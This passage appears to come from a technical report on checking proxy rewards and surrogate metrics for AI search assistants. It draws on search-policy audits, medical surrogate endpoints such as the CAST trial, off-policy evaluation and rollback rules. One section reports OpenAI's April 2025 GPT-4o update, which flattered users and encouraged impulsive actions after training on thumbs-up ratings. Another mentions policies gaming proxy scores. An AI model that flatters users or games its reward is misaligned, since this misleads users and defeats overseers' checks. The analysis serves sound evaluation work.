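The margin between passing and failing is less secure than it looks in the table. The paper defines maximum probability and perplexity by the same formula, the change in the average log-probability of the most likely token, so their correlations should be identical, but they differ by 0.12. Either the description is wrong or the measurement varies by about that much, and entropy leads perplexity by only 0.15.

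The size of the sample is also unclear. The paper gives it as 240 problems, but says only 12 to 27 problems from each of the eight benchmarks qualified, which would total at most 216. It reports one overall correlation, but AdaKP only chooses between hints for the same problem, so a correlation within each problem would have been a more direct test.

However, noise in the leave-one-out accuracy may make the entropy score look worse than it is. If the model solves a problem about half the time, the difference in accuracy between 32 attempts with a hint and 32 without it has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

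After the score passed, Meng and colleagues trained with it and reached an average accuracy of 71.9% on the eight benchmarks. Training with a fixed choice of hints gave 70.1%, and choosing hints by random scores gave 70.3%. The random-score run may have been only about half as long as the main one, which could explain part of the gap. They did not train with maximum probability or perplexity, the other two scores that failed, so the results don't show whether 0.6 is the right pass mark.

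The researchers also ran the audit only on the model before training. To see whether training changes which hints are best, they compared the top 30% of hints for the untrained model with the top 30% for a trained one. The average overlap, measured as the number of shared hints divided by the number of distinct hints across both sets, was 0.54. Some of the difference may be noise, because each set typically contains only about two hints. AdaKP computes its scores with the untrained model throughout training, so they can't reflect any real change.

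### Search-G1: relabelling, permuted credit and human judgements

Search-G1 rewards a model for using the documents it retrieves. A correct answer after a search earns

1 + 0.6 × reliance × need − 0.02 if the policy searched more than once.

The two scoring models described earlier estimate reliance, the probability that the answer would change without the documents, and need, the probability that the model can't answer without searching. A correct answer without a search gets a reward between 1 and 1.5, a wrong answer gets 0.05, and an unreadable one gets −0.1. Every correct answer therefore scores higher than every wrong one, and the proxies only affect how correct answers rank against each other.

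The proxies still have a lot of influence. Among groups whose rollouts were all right or all wrong, rewards differed between rollouts in 47% to 49% of groups on Natural Questions and about 92% on the multi-step questions. Correctness alone would have given these groups no training signal.

Cheng and colleagues first checked the labels they used to train the reliance scorer. Each label records whether the answer changes after they delete the retrieved documents, but the model's earlier reasoning stays in place and may still contain the answer. When they deleted that reasoning too, about 95% of the labels stayed the same. In a further check, they removed differences in how the model sampled the two answers, and 93% to 96% of labels stayed the same. The few label changes still reversed the credit for some rollouts, with 4% to 6% switching between positive and negative advantages.

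Another check is whether the scorer relies on something superficial, such as the length of the response or the number of searches. On Natural Questions, length predicted the labels with an AUROC of only 0.56 and the number of searches with 0.55, compared with 0.96 for the scorer. Among responses with similar lengths and numbers of searches, the scorer's AUROC was still 0.93.

These checks show that the scorer predicts the results of the deletion test, but an answer might change after a deletion only because the prompt looks unusual. The next audit therefore used people's judgements of whether the documents supported the answer. As a control, the researchers shuffled the reliance scores among correct rollouts that shared a question and search penalty. This kept each group's set of scores but removed their connection to individual rollouts.

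The correlation between a rollout's advantage and its human support rating was 0.41 with the real scores, 0.02 with the swapped scores, and 0.08 with the search penalty alone. The calculation compared rollouts only with others for the same question, so easy questions could not inflate the correlation. A correlation of 0.41 is moderate, so many well-supported answers must have received less credit than poorly supported ones.

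For the last audit, three annotators judged 180 correct answers from each trained policy, all given after a search. They rated the documents' support for each answer as full, partial or absent. The researchers also classified the policies' answers to 600 shared questions. Grounded accuracy in the last column counts correct answers that had full support or needed no search, plus half of those with partial support:

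| Training reward | Full support | No support | Grounded accuracy on shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, with a bonus for not searching | 47% | 17% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5 as judge of support | 68% | 8% | 35.5% |
| Search-G1 | 73% | 5% | 36.0% |

Among correct answers, Search-G1 has a clear lead over training with the GPT-5 judge. On the shared questions, the lead shrinks to half a point, well within the margin of error of about 4 points. Part of the difference comes from sampling, because the first two columns cover only answers that each policy got right after a search. Each policy is therefore judged on different questions, and one that searches and succeeds mainly on easy questions can look better supported.

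## Checking deployed policies against real outcomes

A proxy can pass an audit on labelled answers and still give the worse of two policies a higher score. The audit shows whether high-scoring answers tend to be right, but a developer deciding whether to release a new policy needs to know if raising the score also raises accuracy. Medical researchers have long faced the same problem. Their trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as a test result, because the outcome that matters may take years to observe.

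### A higher score and fewer right answers

Suppose a developer tries an old and a new search policy on the same 100 questions. Eighty are ordinary and 20 are contested, meaning that many web pages confidently give a wrong answer. The documents behind each answer have either high relevance (0.9) or low relevance (0.5):

| Questions | Relevance | Right answers, old policy | Right answers, new policy |
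|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | High | 44 of 48 | 52 of 57 |
| Ordinary | Low | 20 of 32 | 12 of 23 |
| Contested | High | 1 of 2 | 5 of 18 |
| Contested | Low | 11 of 18 | 1 of 2 |
| All | | 76 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The new policy raises mean relevance from 0.70 to 0.80. Accuracy stays at 80% on ordinary questions but falls from 60% to 30% on contested ones, so the number of right answers falls from 76 to 70.

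Relevance predicts correctness under both policies. With the old policy, answers are right 90% of the time when relevance is high and 62% when it is low. With the new policy, the figures are 76% and 52%. An audit of either policy alone would therefore support the proxy. But a high score is weaker evidence of correctness under the new policy, because that policy often scores high by finding pages that closely match a contested question but answer it wrongly.

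*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case in breast cancer. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no detectable tumour left after drug treatment had a 56% lower rate of relapse, death and similar events than the other patients. Yet a drug's effect on the share of patients with no detectable tumour explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on these events (95% interval 0% to 25%).

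Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a surrogate can work for individual patients but not for comparing treatments, and each has a counterpart in search:

- The treatment affects the outcome directly. A new policy might fetch relevant but very long pages that the model misreads.
- Something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Easy questions tend to produce both relevant documents and right answers, even if relevance contributes nothing.
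- People act on the surrogate. If an assistant sends answers with low relevance to a human reviewer, a policy that raises relevance also removes the review.

### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate paradox

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict criterion. A surrogate must capture the whole relationship between the treatment and the true outcome, so that among patients with the same surrogate history, the rate of the true outcome doesn't depend on the treatment. For the assistant, this means

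P(correct | relevance, policy) = P(correct | relevance).

The surrogate must also predict the outcome. Relevance does in the example, but it fails the main criterion because high-relevance answers are right 90% of the time under one policy and 76% under the other. Checking this criterion requires labelled answers from both policies, so a developer can't use it to avoid labelling the new policy's answers.

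Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, showed that a treatment can improve a surrogate but harm patients (the surrogate paradox), even when the surrogate meets formal criteria and has a positive effect on the true outcome.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule it out. Applied to the assistant, they are:

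1. Under each policy, answers with higher relevance are at least as likely to be right.
2. For every threshold, the new policy exceeds it at least as often as the old one.
3. At every level of relevance, the new policy is at least as accurate as the old one.

The first step of the proof keeps the old policy's accuracy at each relevance score and changes only how often each score occurs. Scores shift upwards (condition 2) and higher scores mean more right answers (condition 1), so overall accuracy can't fall. The second step replaces the old accuracy at each score with the new policy's, which is no lower (condition 3). The example meets the first two conditions but not the third.

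Condition 2 concerns the whole distribution of relevance scores because a higher average doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. Suppose Prentice's equation holds exactly, with answers right 20% of the time at a relevance of 0.2, 80% at 0.6 and 85% at 1.0, whichever policy produced them. An old policy that always scores 0.6 has an accuracy of 80%. A new one that scores 1.0 on three-quarters of answers and 0.2 on the rest raises mean relevance to 0.8 but lowers accuracy to 69%.

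### The CAST trial

The best-known medical example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of cardiac death, so doctors expected suppressing them to save lives. Regulators approved a drug because it suppressed these heartbeats, but later trials found that it increased cardiac deaths (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*).

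CAST randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo. It enrolled only people whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress, so the treatment had already succeeded on the surrogate. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch. Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, so the drugs increased deaths from the cause they were supposed to prevent. The investigators stopped both drugs early.

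Showing this required comparing deaths between randomly chosen groups. Studying individual patients' heartbeats could not have shown it, because extra beats really were associated with death. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the result from people who had recently had heart attacks to people with quite different heart conditions. Similarly, the results of testing a search policy on one population of users may not apply to another.

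### Randomised comparison with labels on a sample

The most reliable check on a new policy is a randomised comparison, or A/B test, in which annotators label some of the answers:

1. Assign users at random to the old or the new policy, and keep each user on the same one throughout.
2. Define the types of question before looking at any results, and draw a random sample of answers of each type from both policies.
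3. Have annotators judge the answers without knowing which policy wrote them.
4. Calculate the difference in accuracy for each type, then weight each difference by that type's share of traffic.

In the example, the differences are 0 on ordinary questions and −30 points on contested ones, so the overall difference is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−30) = −6 points.

Sampling by type can save many labels. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between accuracies p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% level, each policy needs about

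7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² labels.

Detecting the overall fall from 76% to 70% takes about 855 labels per policy, but detecting the fall from 60% to 30% on contested questions takes only about 40. The developer can use the smaller sample only if they guessed that contested questions might behave differently. Prediction-powered inference can reduce the number of labels further if the developer measures the proxy's error separately for each policy.

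Without labels, randomisation guarantees a fair comparison only of the proxies. For example, an A/B test that measured relevance would correctly show that the new policy raises relevance by 0.10.

### Estimating a new policy's accuracy from old logs

Off-policy evaluation uses logs from an old policy to estimate how well a new one would perform, without exposing users to a policy that may be worse. The standard method, inverse propensity weighting, uses only the logged cases in which the old policy took the action the new one would have chosen, and gives more weight to actions the old policy rarely took.

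Li, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, tested the method in a commercial search engine. With N logged cases, the estimate is

V̂(π) = (1/N) Σ r × 1[π(x) = a] / p,

where x is the context, a the logged action, r its reward and p the probability with which the old system chose it. The bracket equals 1 if the new policy π would have taken the same action and 0 otherwise.

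Suppose an old assistant answers 1,000 questions and decides at random whether to search, with a probability that depends on the question:

| Questions | Number | Probability of searching | Logged searches | Right answers after searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 0.1 | 50 | 45 |
| Hard | 500 | 0.5 | 250 | 150 |

The developer wants to know how accurate the assistant would be if it always searched. The plain average over the logged searches is 195/300 = 65%, which is too low because most of them were for hard questions. The weighted estimate is

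(45/0.1 + 150/0.5) / 1,000 = 75%.

This is correct, because searching gives the right answer to 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, and half the questions are easy. Only the 300 answers that followed a search need labels, because the other 700 cases contribute zero whether or not their answers were right.

The estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, compared with 5 points if the developer ran the new policy on 300 random questions and labelled the answers. Each right answer to an easy question counts ten times, so chance results on a few of them can change the estimate. When the probabilities are very small, Li and colleagues suggest raising any below a chosen minimum to that minimum, which adds a small bias but can greatly reduce the variance.

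The system has to log the context, the action, the reward and the probability it gave that action when it chose. Li and colleagues found that verifying these probabilities was one of the most critical steps. They recommend also logging the random seed, so that engineers can reproduce each choice. In a simpler check, engineers pick one action and give each case a value of 1/p if the system took that action and 1/(1 − p) if it didn't, where p is the action's probability. The average over all cases should be close to 2. If the action's probability is 0.2, the expected average is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 2. Such checks exposed errors in earlier versions of Li and colleagues' data collection.

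For their main test, Li and colleagues randomised which spelling corrections a search engine used. The engine always included the best-scoring correction and added others with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, which limited the harm to users. It logged about 15 million result pages in a week. The method's estimates for another policy closely matched that policy's live results from the same week, while plain averages had much larger errors. Because the reward came from clicks, the test shows that the method can estimate a click measure accurately, but it doesn't show whether clicks measure correctness.

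The method fails when the old policy never took an action that the new policy would take. If the old assistant had never searched on easy questions, the formula would give 150/0.5/1,000 = 30%, as if the new policy would get every easy question wrong. Reweighting can't fix this, because the logs contain no outcomes for searches on easy questions.

This limitation is serious for search agents because the chance that two policies agree shrinks with every decision. If the old policy takes each required action with probability 0.5, only one rollout in 32 matches over five decisions. Free-text queries make matches even rarer, since two policies will rarely write exactly the same query. Li and colleagues note a similar difficulty with ranking, where there are a huge number of possible orders. Off-policy evaluation is therefore most useful when the policy chooses among a few actions, such as search,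 ask, answer or stop.

### Predicting delayed outcomes

Sometimes the true outcome arrives too late for an A/B test. A support assistant might suggest a repair, for example, and the company may want to know whether the machine still works three months later. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The surrogate index*, combine several early signals into a prediction of the delayed outcome:

1. In older data that include the delayed outcome, fit a model that predicts it from the early signals, such as whether the user asked again the next day.
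2. Run a randomised test of the new policy and record the same early signals.
3. Use the model to predict each user's delayed outcome, and compare the average predictions for the two policies.

The method was applied to a job-training programme in California. After only a year and a half, researchers could have used the method to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years.

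The method relies on three assumptions. Users must be assigned to policies at random, or as good as at random once the analysis accounts for known differences between them. The early signals must capture the policy's whole effect on the delayed outcome, which is Prentice's criterion applied to a set of signals. The relationship between the signals and the outcome must be the same in the older data and the new test.

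The example with contested questions shows what happens when the second assumption fails. Under the old policy, accuracy was 90% at high relevance and 62% at low relevance. Applying these rates to the new policy's scores gives a predicted accuracy of 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 62% = 83%, but actual accuracy is 70%. Adding the type of question to the model lowers the prediction to 77%, still too high. The old data contain only two contested questions with high relevance, one of them answered correctly, so the model has almost no data on the cases that the new policy makes common.

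The third assumption can fail as circumstances change. Buyse and colleagues give an example from advanced colorectal cancer, where researchers used the time until the disease progresses as a surrogate for survival. In trials from a period with few later treatments, a drug's effect on this time explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival. In a more recent set of trials, it explained only 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the growing number of later treatments can weaken such surrogates. A search assistant's early signals could likewise become less reliable when its developer replaces the answering model.

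### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

A company that has run many A/B tests can check whether changes that improved a proxy also improved the true aim. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect in a test and the true effect on the long-term aim:

quality = ρ / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the proxy's true effects).

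Here ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the aim. The noise shrinks as the test grows, so the best proxy depends on the number of users:

| Proxy | ρ | Noise ratio in a small test | Quality in a small test | Quality with 100 times as many users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely aligned but noisy | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Loosely aligned but precise | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

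The raw correlation between a proxy and the aim could overstate ρ, making the proxy look better than it is. A test measures both on the same users, so a group that happens to contain unusually active people may score higher on both. Tripuraneni and colleagues often saw correlations of about 0.6 in this noise alone, so they fit a statistical model that separates the noise from the true effects.

One method combines proxies using weights that depend on the size of each A/B test. It was tested with three proxies on 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system. On tests not used to set the weights, the combination had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier way of combining proxies and 0.258 for the best single proxy.

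Even with the best of these figures, a quality of 0.302, a proxy moves in the same direction as the true aim only about 60% of the time if true effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues give a formula for the risk that a change is harmful even though the proxy improved. Under the same assumptions, a change whose measured effect on the proxy is two standard deviations above average still has about a 26% chance of harming the true aim. Reducing that chance to 5% would take an effect more than five standard deviations above average. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues also show that the risk can differ between groups of patients, just as it differs between ordinary and contested questions.

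If a test also measures the true aim, the developer can use both. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, bases the decision on

a × effect on the proxy + (1 − a) × effect on the true aim,

and uses past tests to choose the weight a. The weight on the proxy rises with how closely its effects follow those on the aim and falls as the test grows.

At Netflix, Chou applied this to 15 tests with 50 variants, using clicks as the proxy and plays as the aim. About 60% of variants had a statistically significant effect on clicks, but only 25% had one on plays. With 5 million users in each group, the best weights were 52% for clicks and 48% for plays, but with 25 million, the best weight for plays rose to about 90%. Chou estimated that using clicks alone led to better decisions than using plays alone at every test size in the data, and that using both was better still. A well-aligned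 proxy can therefore be more useful than a noisy measurement of the true aim.

A proxy can mislead even in a large test. As the tests grew in Chou's simulations, a rule based only on the proxy approved more of the changes that had no effect on the true aim. A test with more users detects smaller effects on the proxy, including effects unrelated to the aim.

Both methods assume that a new experiment resembles the old ones. A policy trained to raise relevance may not resemble them, because training selects for any way of raising the score, including the direct manipulation that Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart. A high ρ for relevance, estimated from ordinary product changes, could therefore be of little use for predicting such a policy's real outcomes.

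### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Health systems in the United States used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra-care programmes. They wanted to find the people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted future health-care costs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed how these costs differed from health needs.

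Researchers compared the algorithm's scores with patients' medical records at a large hospital. The scores predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But at the threshold for automatically identifying patients for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Because of unequal access to care, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores.

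The researchers found the problem by comparing the health of groups with the same score, using a measure separate from cost. Checking the scores against cost, the proxy itself, would not have revealed it. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

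### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI wanted answers that were correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour. One of the update's new rewards came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

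In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that several changes had each looked beneficial but may together have made its model more sycophantic. It believes they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably added to the effect because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

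Before release, automated evaluations were generally positive, as were A/B tests that used ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The A/B tests relied on the same kind of signal as the new reward, so behavior that the reward encouraged was likely to score well on them. None of the release evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users.

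The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try certain models before release. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction may be a better proxy, but users can stay satisfied with a wrong answer for months if it never causes a problem they notice.

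### What to monitor and when to roll back

Monitoring should put the proxy and labelled accuracy side by side for each type of question. It helps to convert relevance into the accuracy that it implied under the old policy. These are the figures for the example with contested questions:

| Questions | Policy | Mean relevance | Accuracy implied by relevance | Labelled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
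| Ordinary | Old | 0.74 | 79% | 80% |
| Ordinary | New | 0.79 | 82% | 80% |
| Contested | Old | 0.54 | 65% | 60% |
| Contested | New | 0.86 | 87% | 30% |

Over all questions, the new policy's implied accuracy is 83% and its labelled accuracy is 70%. A developer might attribute this 13-point gap to an imperfect proxy. On contested questions alone, the gap is 57 points. The table can also include entropy reduction, converted in the same way.

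Each record should also include the number of labels, the versions of the policy, retriever and grader, and how often the assistant searched, asked or stopped. A new grader can raise the proxy reward even if the answers don't change. A policy can raise the accuracy of its answers by stopping more often, so the developer needs to know what share of questions it answered.

A developer should write the rule for rolling back before the release, when there is no result to defend. One possible rule uses the difference in labelled accuracy between the new policy and the old one, with its 95% interval:

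- Roll back if the whole interval is below zero for any type of question.
- Expand the release if the whole interval is above −5 points for every type.
- Otherwise, keep the release at its current size and collect more labels, up to a fixed deadline. If the evidence is still unclear by then, roll back.

With 100 labels for each policy, the interval for contested questions runs from −43 to −17 points, so the developer rolls back. For ordinary questions, it runs from −11 to +11, which is too wide to justify expanding the release. Narrowing it to 5 points on either side would take about 490 labels per policy. Detecting a large harm therefore takes far fewer labels than ruling out a small one.

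Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. With five types of question, ten weekly checks on fresh labels and no real difference between the policies, there would be about a 72% chance that at least one interval falls entirely below zero. Wider intervals, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, keep the total risk to about 5%. The interval for contested questions would then run from about −51 to −9, so the developer would still roll back. A team that can switch policies quickly may prefer the narrower intervals, because an unnecessary rollback does little harm compared with weeks of wrong answers.

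Labels take time to arrive, so a sudden rise or fall in a proxy should trigger extra labelling of the affected questions. The rule should also let expert reviewers halt a release for a problem that no metric covers, as some of OpenAI's testers might have done.

A team can roll back only if the old policy still runs, along with the retriever and document index it depends on. Leaving a small random share of users on the old policy keeps all three running and provides a current comparison. If accuracy falls under both policies in the same week, the cause is probably a change in the questions or the web, and rolling back won't help.
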